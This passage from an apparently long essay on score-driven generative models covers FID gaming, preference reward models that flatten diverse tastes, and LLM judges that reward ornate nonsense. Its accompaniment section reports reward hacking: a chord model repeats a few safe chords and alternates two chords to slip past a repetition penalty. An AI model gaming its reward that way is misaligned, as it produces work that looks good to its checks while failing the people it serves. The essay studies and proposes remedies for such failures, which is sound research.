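The comparison network could also increase the distance without finding any new difference. Doubling every number in its embeddings quadruples the Fréchet distance. Gao and colleagues prevent this by rescaling the embeddings so that those of real pictures always have about the same spread in every direction. Without this step, training became unstable and FID rose to 10.69.

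With it, the remedy improved FID, and the improvement carried over to networks not used in training. The average ratio on three such networks fell from 8.45 to 6.03 for one small generator and from 5.46 to 3.20 for a larger one. Another family of generators improved only modestly, for example from 2.72 to 2.57. Adding a conventional GAN discriminator instead improved the small generator's FID but worsened its ratio on the networks not used in training. Gao and colleagues' pictures also look cleaner. But corpus similarity is still the goal, and the changing network only makes the comparison with ImageNet harder to game.

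### Training on predicted enjoyment

Music generators can also be trained to raise a numerical score for each piece. Jonason, Casini and Sturm (2025), in *SMART*, trained a piano model by reinforcement learning, using a network's predictions of how much people would enjoy ten-second clips as the reward. After 200 rounds, the model wrote more notes, left fewer pauses and varied its loudness more. Fourteen listeners from a computer science department rated its clips 1.22 points higher on a ten-point scale than the original model's, so moderate optimisation of an imperfect score can help.

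The score was imperfect. The model's clips often scored higher than recordings of real pianists, which Jonason and colleagues take as a sign of the predictor's limits rather than the model's superiority. Changing only the sampled piano sound also moved the average predicted enjoyment for a batch of ten pieces from 5.35 to 6.60.

The researchers then trained the model for 1,000 rounds without the penalty that had kept it close to its original version. Predicted enjoyment rose further, but the pieces became much more alike. The listening test included only the milder version, so it does not show whether people would have enjoyed each piece less. Even if they enjoyed each piece no less, the similarity would be a drawback for a composer who wants several ideas to choose from.

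### Safe chords in live accompaniment

Repetition is a more immediate problem when a musician plays with the model live. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that adds chords to a melody as someone plays it. The model must choose each chord before it receives the note the chord will accompany. Training only on finished songs prepares it badly for this, because such songs rarely contain wrong guesses or recoveries from them.

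Reinforcement learning lets a model that adds chords to a melody practise recovering from mistakes. The main reward measured how well the chords fitted the melody, using networks trained to tell real pairs of melody and chords from mismatched ones. The model learned to repeat a few simple chords that fit most melodies, which improved its harmony but made its accompaniments monotonous. This looks like an extremal effect. In real songs, chords that fit the melody also tend to form varied progressions, but the reward stayed high after the model's accompaniments had lost that variety.

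Wu and colleagues already had two safeguards in place. One penalised the model for playing the same chord more than four times in a row, which it could avoid by alternating between two chords. The other, a common safeguard in reinforcement learning, penalised it for straying from a reference model trained on the corpus:

objective = reward − β × (average of log(p / r))

Here p and r are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model, respectively, give to a chord. If p is 0.9 and r is 0.3, the logarithm of p/r is about 1.1. With the study's β of 0.001, that chord adds only 0.0011 to the penalty. A larger β might have preserved more variety, but it would also have limited how well the model learned to adapt. Another possible weakness is that the penalty can stay small even when the progression as a whole is dull, because a common chord may be quite likely at each step.

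The remedy, called GAPT, adds a discriminator that learns to tell chord sequences in the corpus from those the model is currently producing. If the discriminator gives a sequence a probability D of coming from the corpus, the model receives an extra reward of

−log(1 − D)

The extra reward is 0.11 when the discriminator's score D is 0.1 and 2.30 when D is 0.9. A sequence that keeps returning to two chords is easy to recognise as generated, so it receives little extra reward. The discriminator also continues to learn, so a shortcut that works at first should later stop working. But if the discriminator improved too quickly, almost every sequence would receive no extra reward, and the model would have no guide to improvement. After an initial period, the program therefore updates the discriminator only when the model's recent extra rewards average more than 1, which corresponds to a D of about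 0.63.

Wu and colleagues tested the systems on melodies from songs held out of training. They measured harmony as the share of time the melody note belonged to the chord. They measured diversity with the Vendi Score, which estimates how many distinct patterns a set contains, so ten identical progressions score 1 and ten completely different ones score 10.

| System | Melody notes in the chord | Diversity |
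|---|---|---|
| Trained only to match the corpus | 36.8% | 29.5 |
| ReaLchords, an earlier system | 48.4% | 21.0 |
| GAPT without the discriminator | 47.6% | 20.8 |
| GAPT | 49.7% | 26.6 |
| Real songs | 72.7% | 27.9 |

The discriminator restored most of the lost variety without reducing harmony. The diversity figure for GAPT comes from a good run, but its average over three runs was still 25.5, compared with 20.9 without the discriminator. With a different reinforcement learning method, the discriminator raised diversity from 16.9 to 26.6. On a collection of songs excluded from training, it raised diversity from 8.0 to 11.3, about the same as the real songs' 11.0. However, the diversity score was not an independent check, because it used embeddings from a network that also supplied part of the training reward.

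Twelve experienced musicians then played with three of the systems without knowing which was which. With each, they played a fixed melody, improvised with a change of key, and improvised while watching the upcoming chords. GAPT had the highest average rating for harmony, speed of adaptation and the player's sense of control. Its lead over ReaLchords was statistically significant for speed and control, but not for harmony. One musician complained that ReaLchords "just keeps giving me the same two chords". Another found the chords of the model trained only on the corpus "not really matching", although it sometimes played unusual progressions.

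The live trial cannot show how much of this improvement came from the discriminator, because ReaLchords was also trained on only one of GAPT's three song collections and without another term that encourages variety. The version of GAPT without the discriminator would have been a better comparison, but the musicians did not play with it. The tests on recorded melodies did include that version, and there the discriminator clearly increased variety.

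The discriminator measures a form of corpus similarity, but its role here differs from FID's as a training target. The goal is to follow the musician, and resemblance to real songs only limits how the model can do so. Resemblance was a poor goal on its own, since the model trained only to match the corpus had the worst harmony, although its chords were the most varied. When Wu and colleagues doubled the weight of the discriminator's reward, harmony fell from 49.7 to 45.6 per cent and diversity did not improve.

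Using corpus similarity as a restraint can also hinder unusual requests. The songs in this corpus are pop and folk, and their chords usually change often. A musician might want two chords repeated for five minutes to build tension, and the discriminator would tend to penalise that just as it penalises the shortcut. The musician would need a different corpus for the discriminator, or a lower weight on its reward.

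## What is lost when models are tuned to average taste?

Training on human preferences lets a generator depart from its corpus, because people can prefer works unlike any that already exist. It can also make the output more enjoyable, as it did for the piano model trained on predicted enjoyment. But a preference reward model usually gives each work one score for everybody, even though people want different things. A generator trained on that score may stop producing what a minority likes, or what a user has explicitly asked for.

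### How choices become a score

In *TuneJury*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a typical preference reward model for music. Existing networks turn each clip and its written prompt into embeddings, and a small new network turns those embeddings into a single score, s. Training adjusts the small network so that its scores predict which of two clips, A and B, people choose.

The predicted probability that a listener chooses A is

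1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

If A and B have equal scores, the predicted probability that a listener prefers A is 50 per cent. It rises to 73 per cent if A leads by 1 point and 88 per cent if A leads by 2. The formula does not account for who is listening, so if two people with opposite tastes hear the same pair, their choices pull the prediction towards 50 per cent, just as two careless answers would.

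Developers who train a generator on the score often use the same safeguard as in the accompaniment study, a penalty with weight β for straying from the original generator. The generator that best balances score and penalty produces each work with a probability proportional to

original probability × e^(score / β)

A smaller β therefore makes the generator concentrate more heavily on high-scoring works.

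### When two groups disagree

Suppose half of an audience likes harsh pictures and half likes soft ones. A generator can make a harsh, a soft or a bland picture. People choose the kind they like over the bland picture 70 per cent of the time, but they choose the opposite kind over the bland picture only 5 per cent of the time.

Across the whole audience, the harsh and soft pictures each beat the bland one in (70 + 5) / 2 = 37.5 per cent of comparisons, and each beats the other half the time. A reward model can fit these results exactly by giving harsh and soft a score of 0 and bland a score of log(62.5 / 37.5), or 0.51. The bland picture gets the highest score although it is neither group's favourite.

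Training can turn this small lead into nearly uniform output. If the original generator made each kind a third of the time, the bland picture's share would rise to 45 per cent with a β of 1, and to 99 per cent with a β of 0.1.

The compromise wins here because people's dislikes are stronger than their likes. If 80 per cent of the audience preferred soft pictures, a soft picture would beat the bland one in 57 per cent of comparisons, and the generator would serve the majority instead. If the groups were equal and everyone always chose according to their taste, all three pictures would tie. In each case, the scores don't show that a large part of the audience, either half or a fifth, loves harsh pictures.

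The team behind the image generator FLUX.1 Krea argued that averaging people's tastes leads to compromises that satisfy nobody. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) cite this argument in *Position*, a paper against tuning image generators to a universal standard of beauty.

Some developers remove disagreement before training. HPSv3, a 2025 image reward model, was trained only on pairs of pictures for which confidence in the raters' agreement exceeded 95 per cent. Raters also had to match professional artists' judgements 80 per cent of the time to qualify. This filtering is sensible if disagreement mostly comes from carelessness, but it would discard every comparison in the example above. The model would then have to score harsh pictures by extrapolating from pairs on which raters agree.

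### Asking for unpretty pictures

Guo and colleagues tested what happens when a user wants an image that most people would rate poorly. They had Qwen3-VL, a large vision-language model, rewrite 300 COCO captions of everyday scenes so that each asked for two to four unattractive qualities, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or a gloomy mood. They took the descriptions of these qualities from the instructions given to another reward model's raters on what to mark as bad.

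Ten image generators each made one picture from the original caption and one from the unpretty request. The researchers then gave both pictures and the unpretty request to several scoring models. If a scoring model measures fit to the request, it should give the better-fitting picture a higher score.

The researchers again used Qwen3-VL to decide which picture that was, and discarded ties. People checked a sample of its decisions, and their agreement with it was strong (a kappa of 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But the same model also wrote the requests, so its interpretation of words such as "gloomy" may have influenced both the requests and the judgments.

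HPSv3 chose the right picture only 38 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. CLIP and BLIP, two older networks that match pictures with text and were not trained on preferences, were right 91 and 97 per cent of the time. These high figures may overstate their ability, because the published results imply that the right answer was nearly always the picture made from the unpretty request, and a program that always chose that picture would also have done very well. On a measure that does not depend on this imbalance, where 0.5 is chance, HPSv3 scored 0.39, CLIP 0.81 and BLIP 0.89.

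A second test isolated emotion. The researchers generated pictures of happy people, then used an image editor to make the same people sad, angry or afraid. To pass, each scoring model had to score the edited picture higher than the original when given a prompt that described the negative emotion.

| Scoring model | Unpretty requests | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 97% | 96% | 79% | 95% |
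| ImageReward | 76% | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv3 | 38% | 19% | 32% | 44% |

ImageReward's developers built it on BLIP, which could recognise an angry face. The drop from 96 per cent for BLIP to 55 per cent for ImageReward therefore probably comes from the added training on people's preferences. Editing may also have left small defects that lowered the scores of the negative pictures, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because HPSv3 did much worse on anger than on sadness and the researchers had edited both.

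Guo and colleagues do not regard these results as malfunctions. The reward models favour what most people find attractive, as their developers intended. The problem arises when developers use the models' scores to judge whether a picture is what the user wanted.

### Generators that smile too much

Training on these scores can pass the preference on to the pictures. DanceFlux is a version of the image generator Flux Dev, further trained on two scores, one for general appeal and one for fit to the prompt. In about 64 per cent of cases, its picture for a prompt requesting unpretty qualities showed those qualities no better than its picture for the ordinary caption.

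Guo and colleagues also wrote 30 neutral prompts with a blank for the emotion, and used BLIP to measure how clearly each generated face showed the emotion requested. On a scale from 0 to 1, DanceFlux scored 0.61 for happy faces, against 0.50 for Flux Dev. But it scored lower than Flux Dev for angry faces (0.27 against 0.51), fearful faces (0.33 against 0.50) and sad faces (0.36 against 0.48). Flux Dev, which had less of this training, would be the better choice for someone illustrating a horror story.

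The damage varied between generators. A version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained on PickScore, another preference reward model, made prettier pictures than the original but was not significantly worse at following the requests for unattractive images. FLUX.1 Krea did best in the Flux family, although it was also trained on preferences. Its developers used their own team's taste instead of a general average and started from a less tuned version of the model, and either choice could explain the result.

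### Photographs and paintings

Generated pictures look polished even when someone asks for the opposite, so Guo and colleagues repeated the test with 2,928 real photographs that deliberately used blur, grain, harsh exposure and similar effects. For each one, a generator made a clean picture of the same subject. HPSv3 scored both pictures against a description that included the effect. On a scale of roughly 0 to 15, it rated the clean picture 5.9 points higher on average. For photographs that imitated damaged film, the gap was 13.2 points.

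HPSv3, a model trained to predict which images people prefer, gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* a score of 5.23, while polished AI images often score 10 to 15. About 10,000 paintings averaged 5.86, which would place human art tenth of twelve in an August 2025 ranking of image generators. BLIP, an image-text model, matched the paintings to their captions almost perfectly, so a network could recognise what they showed.

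These scores show that if a developer used HPSv3 as a general measure of artistic quality, training to raise the score would push the generator away from pictures like Munch's *The Scream*. They are weak evidence of whether the painting is better than an AI picture, because the raters behind HPSv3 were not trying to judge its place in the history of art.

### Is pleasing the majority a sensible default?

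The obvious defense of tuning models to average taste is that most users want attractive pictures, and a company has good reason to provide them. Blur and bad lighting are also usually mistakes, so it may seem odd to complain that a generator avoids them.

Guo and colleagues reply that, of the qualities they tested, only lack of clarity is plausibly a technical flaw, but that photographers use blur to suggest motion or feeling. They accept that a system may favour general taste when the user has not said otherwise. They object when it replaces what a user explicitly asked for with something prettier, which also suggests to the user that the original idea was wrong. They call this "reversed alignment" because it adapts the user to the model.

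The paper also argues that developers can serve both tastes, since Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image produce both conventionally attractive pictures and convincing unpretty ones. This is the strongest reply, because it means the majority would not have to give anything up. It also limits the paper's criticism, since it suggests that preference training does harm when it outweighs the prompt, and that better training can avoid this. The argument that users adapt to the model is more speculative, because the experiments measured pictures and scores and did not follow users to see whether their taste changed.

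### Who rated the pictures

A score can shape a generator before any preference training by determining which pictures go into its training corpus. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) audits the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which helped select the training pictures for early versions of Stable Diffusion. The predictor uses a picture's CLIP embedding to estimate how people would rate it from 1 to 10. It was trained on ratings from three collections.

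| Collection | Pictures | Average ratings per picture | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 | 210 | Members of an English-language photography contest site |
| SAC | 146,372 | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 1.5 | 18 AI enthusiasts |

For more than a third of the training pictures, the "average taste" was usually one person's opinion. Fifty volunteers supplied 87 per cent of the ratings in Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (SAC). Christoph Schuhmann, the founder of LAION, built the predictor alone and explained in a video that his personal taste had guided how he weighted each collection.

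In the contests that produced the AVA ratings, members marked each photograph against others on the same theme, and photographs on themes such as fear got lower marks overall. A predictor that ignores the theme can therefore learn to treat frightening pictures as bad ones. The AVA paper also found that the photographs people disagreed about most tended to be unconventional. The dataset includes the full spread of marks for each photograph, but the predictor learned only from the averages.

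LAION published sets of pictures whose predicted aesthetic scores met different minimums. About 1.2 billion pictures scored at least 4.5, but only about 625,000, or one in 1,900 of those, scored at least 6.5. Pictures whose captions mentioned women were more likely than average to be in the smaller set, and pictures whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely.

Taylor and colleagues then ran the predictor on 249,351 images of works from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Of these, 177 scored 6.5 or more, including 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. None came from the museum's departments of Islamic, Egyptian or African art. The researchers interpret this as a bias towards Western taste, but the type of object matters too. Those departments hold many three-dimensional objects, and Greek and Roman art, which is central to the Western tradition, had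 the lowest median score of all.

A collection of mostly Western paintings avoids much of that difficulty. The predictor gave scores of at least 6.5 to 208 of 214 pictures by Edouard Cortès, who painted Paris streets, but to only one of 762 by Pablo Picasso and none of 479 by Salvador Dalí. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings scored that high. Impressionism once looked like an error and is now among the safest choices, so its median score, one of the highest, fits Martindale's account of taste.

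Taylor and colleagues suggest describing the predictor as a measure of photorealism. People who want photorealistic pictures could then use it sensibly, and nobody would mistake it for a measure of beauty. It is unclear how much the predictor influences today's generators, because most developers no longer disclose how they choose their training pictures.

### Value capture

Some researchers have also come to define beauty by the predictor's scores, though the predictor was one person's convenient tool for sorting pictures and was supposed to estimate beauty. Taylor and colleagues mention a study that defined the aesthetics of generated images as the percentage scoring above 6.5.

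The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this kind of change value capture. People begin with rich and subtle values, enter a setting that offers a simplified, often numerical version of them, and come to reason with the simplified version instead. Someone who starts walking for health and pleasure may end up caring about the step count. Guo and colleagues apply the idea to image generation, where high reward scores replace beautiful pictures as the goal.

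After value capture, a developer wants the high score itself, whereas under Goodhart's law the developer still wants beautiful pictures and can be disappointed when a high-scoring model doesn't produce them. Value capture is therefore harder to notice, because nobody is comparing the score with anything else.

The idea applies better to people than to generators, because a generator's objective is the score from the start and it has no richer value to lose. The risk is to the developers who choose the objective and to the artists who begin to judge their own work by it. Guo and colleagues give reasons to expect this, but their experiments do not test it.

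### A preference for the familiar

Average taste can narrow a model's output even when everybody has the same taste. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people who rate text tend to favour wording that is familiar and easy to process. They call this typicality bias, and write the reward for a text as

reward = true quality + α × log(probability of the text)

The probability comes from a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained on preferences. If α is above zero, the more predictable of two equally good texts gets the higher reward.

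To estimate α, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a collection of rated answers to users' questions. Both answers in a pair had the same correctness rating, and the more predictable one was usually rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, and neither result is plausibly due to chance.

Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clearly written answer may be both more predictable and more helpful, in which case raters were right to prefer it. Most of HelpSteer's questions are also unlike requests for poems or stories, so the bias could be larger or smaller in creative work.

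When works are equally good, training on such a reward changes each work's probability, p, to something proportional to

p^(1 + α/β)

Suppose a base model ends a story in one of three ways, with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. If the endings are equally good, even a slight preference for the familiar determines which one tuning favours. When α equals β, the probabilities become 66, 24 and 11 per cent. When α is four times β, the most typical ending appears 92 per cent of the time.

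This differs from most of the failures in earlier sections because the reward model has correctly learned what raters prefer. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that collecting more preference data does not remove the effect. It also reports that loss of variety is not inevitable, since some models, depending on the data, produce more varied output than the texts they are meant to match.

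Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training. The user asks for five stories instead of one, each with its estimated probability. In their tests on poems, stories and jokes, the output was 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as with a direct request. They found this better than asking for a list without probabilities, but *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found it no better, and sometimes worse, on other open-ended questions. The benefit may therefore come mainly from asking for several answers at once, which lets the model avoid repeating itself.

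### How alike are the answers?

Someone who asks for one story cannot tell that thousands of other people are getting nearly the same one, and rating each story separately doesn't reveal this either. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for this repetition by sending 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 language models, 50 times each. They measured the similarity of the answers' embeddings, with 1 as the maximum.

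For 79 per cent of the pairings of a model with a request, the model's answers to that request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Two models from the same company gave an identical motto for a social media page about success: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

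These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar good, varied answers would be. Unrelated answers to different requests score only 0.1 to 0.2, but any two answers to the same request share a subject and a format. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed many of the original answers and compared pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8. The same-request pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so a shared subject and format do not explain all of the similarity.

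Counting ideas directly gives a clearer picture. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 per cent of the 750 answers used a river. The next most common image, a sculptor, appeared in 18.4 per cent, partly because some answers offered several metaphors. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried. The river is also among the oldest human metaphors for time, and neither study had a usable set of human answers to compare with the models' answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

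Different instructions helped somewhat. When the researchers told the models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 per cent of classifiable answers. The number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase, and nobody checked whether the new metaphors were good.

Neither study establishes that preference training caused the sameness, and Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open. Models from different companies also learn from much of the same web text, and some may have learned from each other's output.

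One study examined how well automatic scores cope with differences in taste. It collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers, far more per answer than most preference datasets have. Reward models agreed less with the average rating when people disagreed about an answer, or when answers were similar in quality. This is partly statistical, because small differences in quality and disagreement among raters both lower correlations. But developers also most need help from a score in these cases, because no answer is obviously best.

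### What music preference data leaves out

TuneJury was trained on about 17,500 comparisons, whose sources limit what its score can represent. About 71 per cent came from the Zurich survey by Grötschla and colleagues. Most of the rest came from MusicPrefs, by Huang and colleagues, and SongEval, a set of professional musicians' ratings of whole songs. A few hundred were votes by visitors to Music Arena, a website that plays two generated clips for comparison.

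On 2,035 held-out pairs, TuneJury predicted the listener's choice 71 per cent of the time, which may be close to the best possible result for a single score. When two of the researchers judged 30 Music Arena pairs, one agreed with the recorded vote on only 19 and the other on only 21, although they agreed with each other on 26. The sample is small, but it suggests that much of what TuneJury fails to predict is individual taste.

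The score is also a weak measure of whether a clip fits its prompt. On a separate set of rated clips, its rank correlation was 0.61 with musicality but only 0.25 with fit to the prompt. This is unsurprising given the training data, since the MusicPrefs listeners never saw the prompts and SongEval does not include any. In the other sources, each vote combines everything the listener cared about, so it does not show whether a clip won for its mood, sound quality or tune. TuneJury might well give a high score to a pleasant clip even if the composer from the first section had asked for fear.

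Kim and colleagues list other gaps:

- **Human recordings.** Only the Zurich survey included them. In a test with four generators and a set of real music, people rated the real music highest for musicality, but TuneJury ranked it third.
- **Singing.** Few of the comparisons involve vocals.
- **Long pieces.** TuneJury averages its audio embeddings over time. A piece that builds slowly to a shock could therefore score much like one that spreads the same sounds evenly.
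- **New generators.** On votes from February and March 2026, after its training data ended, TuneJury agreed with listeners only about 54 per cent of the time. About 100 new comparisons were enough to recover some 5 percentage points.

The researchers also used TuneJury to train a small audio generator. They had it make 900 clips, then trained it further on the 90 with the highest TuneJury scores. At the most aggressive setting, the generator's average score rose from −0.26 to 0.15, but its distance from a set of real music (MAD) also rose, from 1.76 to 2.43. When they repeated the process over several rounds at a gentler setting, even the TuneJury score began to fall.

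No listeners judged the clips, and a greater distance from real music does not prove that they got worse. In another experiment, the researchers left the generators unchanged and adjusted only the random noise they start from. For a generator with a low initial score, this raised the score, reduced the distance from real music and improved the fit to the prompt. For one with a higher initial score, the score also rose, but the distance grew by almost half and the fit to the prompt got slightly worse. The preference score seems most useful for correcting faults that nearly all listeners dislike. Once those are gone, a higher score is more likely to reflect one kind of taste.

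## Can language models judge creative writing?

A music reward model such as TuneJury learns one fixed score from past choices. A large language model can follow plain-language instructions, so a developer could ask it whether a story is frightening or whether its ending suits a commission. In principle, this makes an LLM judge better suited to expressive goals than a single score for everybody, but its usefulness depends on how closely its verdicts match those of readers and on which qualities it favors when they differ.

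Developers may ask a language model to rate a story, such as from 1 to 5 for creativity, or to choose the better of two stories. They may also give it a rubric that divides quality into parts such as plot and character and describes what earns each mark. The model's verdict can also serve as the reward when training a story generator. Ratings let developers compare thousands of stories directly, but the marks can bunch near the top of the scale. Choosing between two stories avoids this, but the judge may favour whichever comes first. Careful developers therefore ask twice and swap the order.

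Using language models to judge stories is appealing mostly for practical reasons, because a story has no correct answer to check it against. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) describe human evaluation of stories as expensive, slow and prone to disagreement. They add that older automatic scores, which count the words a story shares with a reference text, miss the story's coherence and originality.

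### Full marks for almost everything

Tutone and colleagues compared a judge's ratings of stories with those of 115 volunteer readers, who rated stories from 1 to 5 for creativity and ten related qualities. The 100 human stories came from a Reddit forum where people post fiction in response to prompts. Five language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, each wrote 20 stories of 200 to 500 words from other prompts on the forum.

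The judge was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available model. It rated each quality in a fresh conversation, so a high mark for fluency could not influence the mark for originality. Neither the readers nor the judge was told who had written the stories. The table gives average ratings for five of the 11 qualities.

| Quality | Readers, human stories | Readers, AI stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, AI stories |
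|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |

Readers found the two sets largely equal. The differences were statistically significant only for authenticity and elaboration, where the AI stories did better. The judge rated the AI stories significantly higher on all 11 qualities.

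Llama's creativity scores averaged 5.00 for the AI stories and 4.90 for the human ones. This gap of 0.10 is weak evidence of favouritism because it is about the same as the readers' gap of 0.11. However, the gap could not have been larger, because 5.00 is the top of the scale. The novelty scores are stronger evidence, since Llama rated the AI stories 0.70 higher than the human ones and the readers rated them only 0.15 higher. Llama wrote none of the stories, so it was favouring AI prose in general and not its own work.

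Because the judge gave every AI story full marks, it is also useless for choosing among them. This may be partly because its instructions defined 5 as clear, strong evidence of a quality, while the readers' scale defined 5 as "excellent". A story can show clear evidence of creativity without being excellent, so a stricter scale might have spread the marks out.

The judge's marks for the human stories varied more, but they followed the readers' ratings only loosely. The Kendall correlation for creativity was 0.23. If there were no ties, the judge would have ranked about 62 per cent of story pairs in the same order as the readers, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The correlation was 0.01 for surprise and highest for elaboration, at 0.31. Elaboration was also the quality most closely linked to the judge's own creativity marks, which had no relation to its marks for surprise. Readers' creativity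 ratings were more closely linked to novelty, originality and surprise. The judge therefore seems to have treated rich detail as a sign of creativity.

Some of the disagreement comes from the readers' ratings, because each story had only about 2.2 on average. If two readers' ratings of the same stories correlated at 0.3, for example, even a judge that gave every story its true average rating would correlate with averages of so few ratings at only about 0.7. Language may also have played a part. Of the 115 readers, 105 were native Italian speakers, and the website offered every story in Italian as well as English. Gemini had translated the human stories, so some readers may have rated human plots in an AI's prose, which could have made the human and AI stories seem more alike.

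Simpler automatic scores did no better. The Creativity Index correlated at only 0.07 with readers' creativity ratings and at no more than 0.11 with their ratings of any other quality. Perplexity correlated at −0.23 with effectiveness, so readers tended to rate predictable stories as slightly more effective. The strongest positive correlation, 0.29, was between elaboration and a measure of repetitive grammar.

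These results show that one judge, Llama 3.3, performed poorly with one set of instructions. Llama 3.3 is older than all five models whose stories it graded. Tutone and colleagues chose it because it was open and affordable to run, and they did not test GPT-5 or Claude 4 as judges.

### Ornate nonsense

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested newer judges, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* reports that Heilig began with three plain sentences about a man walking down a street in the rain and seeing a surveillance camera. Heilig then added words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and asked the models to rate each version's literary quality out of 10. One of the most extreme versions included the phrase "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum".

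The models consistently rated such nonsense above the plain sentences, even when they reasoned at length before answering. Adding nonsense to an argument could also make them judge it more or less favorably.

The plain version is a weak baseline, since its three sentences are not good literature, and a reader might well find some of the altered versions more interesting. The problem is that the ratings stayed high even after the altered versions had lost their meaning. The Star reports the direction of this effect but not its size, so it is hard to say how often the effect would change a verdict on two competent stories.

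In published fiction, unusual imagery often accompanies skill, so a language model judge can learn to associate the two. A generator that kept adding imagery to raise its score would soon leave the range in which the association holds, a failure that resembles an extremal Goodhart effect.

Heilig had published a similar experiment in August 2025. GPT later began to call some of the test phrases a "literary experiment", which made Heilig suspect that OpenAI had adjusted the model to recognise them. If so, those phrases no longer test for the weakness, and a developer checking a new judge would need new ones.

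Henry Shevlin, a researcher at the University of Cambridge who was not involved, agreed that such phrases can short-circuit a model's judgement but doubted that people are very different. An opinion piece in The Straits Times, *AI stories aren’t inevitably ‘not art’*, offers some support for his doubt. It discusses a regional winner of the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize, which the judges admired although the columnist found several of its similes nonsensical, including a woman who is "big in the way of women who never apologise to furniture". The columnist's objections do not prove that the judges were wrong. Some readers also suspected that AI had written the story, which its author, Jamir Nazir, denies.

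Even if people are just as easily impressed, relying on a single model adds the risk that the same weakness could affect the judgment of every story. The members of a prize jury presumably have somewhat different weaknesses. Shevlin also warned that processes with little human oversight would be easy to exploit.

### What lowers a judge's marks

Heilig added ornament to an almost empty text, whereas Moëll (2026), in *What is Good?*, took five passages by admired authors and weakened one feature at a time. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 marked each version out of 10, and Moëll ran the whole procedure five times.

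Simplifying a passage's vocabulary lowered its score by only 0.4 points on average. Replacing its distinctive voice with a generic one lowered the score by 2.3 points, simplifying its structure by 2.8, and making all the changes at once by 5.6. The effect also depended on the author. Replacing the voice lowered Virginia Woolf's score by 5.7 points but George Orwell's by only 0.4, which is plausible because Orwell's prose is already plain.

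This judge was clearly doing more than counting impressive words. This is compatible with Heilig's result, because a judge can detect when good prose gets worse and still overrate bad prose that is ornate. The two researchers also tested different models. Developers should run both kinds of test before trusting a judge.

Moëll also found that the judge's explanations were a poor guide to its scores. The explanations praised vocabulary, but simpler vocabulary made little difference to the score. A writer who relied on them to revise a story could work mostly on something that hardly affects the score.

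A text's reputation may also affect its score. DeepSeek R1 named the author or work for 6 of 30 texts, all of them literature or prestigious journalism. Five well-known literary openings averaged 9.3, while Moëll's own imitations of their styles averaged 7.8. The imitations were probably worse, so the gap does not isolate the effect of fame. Fame also cannot explain all of the scores, since the damaged passages from famous works lost marks.

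Labeling a text as written by a human or an AI has a clearer effect. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) found that these labels led judges to reverse how they applied their criteria, and that this bias was stronger in AI judges than in people. Developers can avoid this bias by removing the labels, as Tutone and colleagues did.

Saakyan and colleagues found that an LLM judge's novelty ratings matched experts' preferences between passages more closely than a cruder n-gram score did. Like the Creativity Index, the judge may have succeeded partly by identifying the human passage in each pair. Even so, the result shows that LLM judges do not always favour AI prose.

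### Does training narrow a judge's taste?

Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, tends to make its writing more predictable. A model used as a judge has usually been through similar training. If that training also made the judge favor predictable stories, it would not score a generator higher for learning to write more originally.

In September 2026, Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* with two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. Both families have public versions from each stage of training: a base model, a version trained to imitate example answers, and a later version also trained on people's or models' preferences between answers. Every version wrote stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family.

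Zephyr's stories became more predictable after the model learned from example answers. Their perplexity, as measured by an outside model, fell from about 8.2 to 4.9. OLMo-2's writing also became more predictable, but by less.

To measure taste, the researchers asked each judge which of two stories was better and read off the probability it gave to each answer. They then fitted

probability of choosing story X = a + b × (difference in surprise) + c × (difference in log length)

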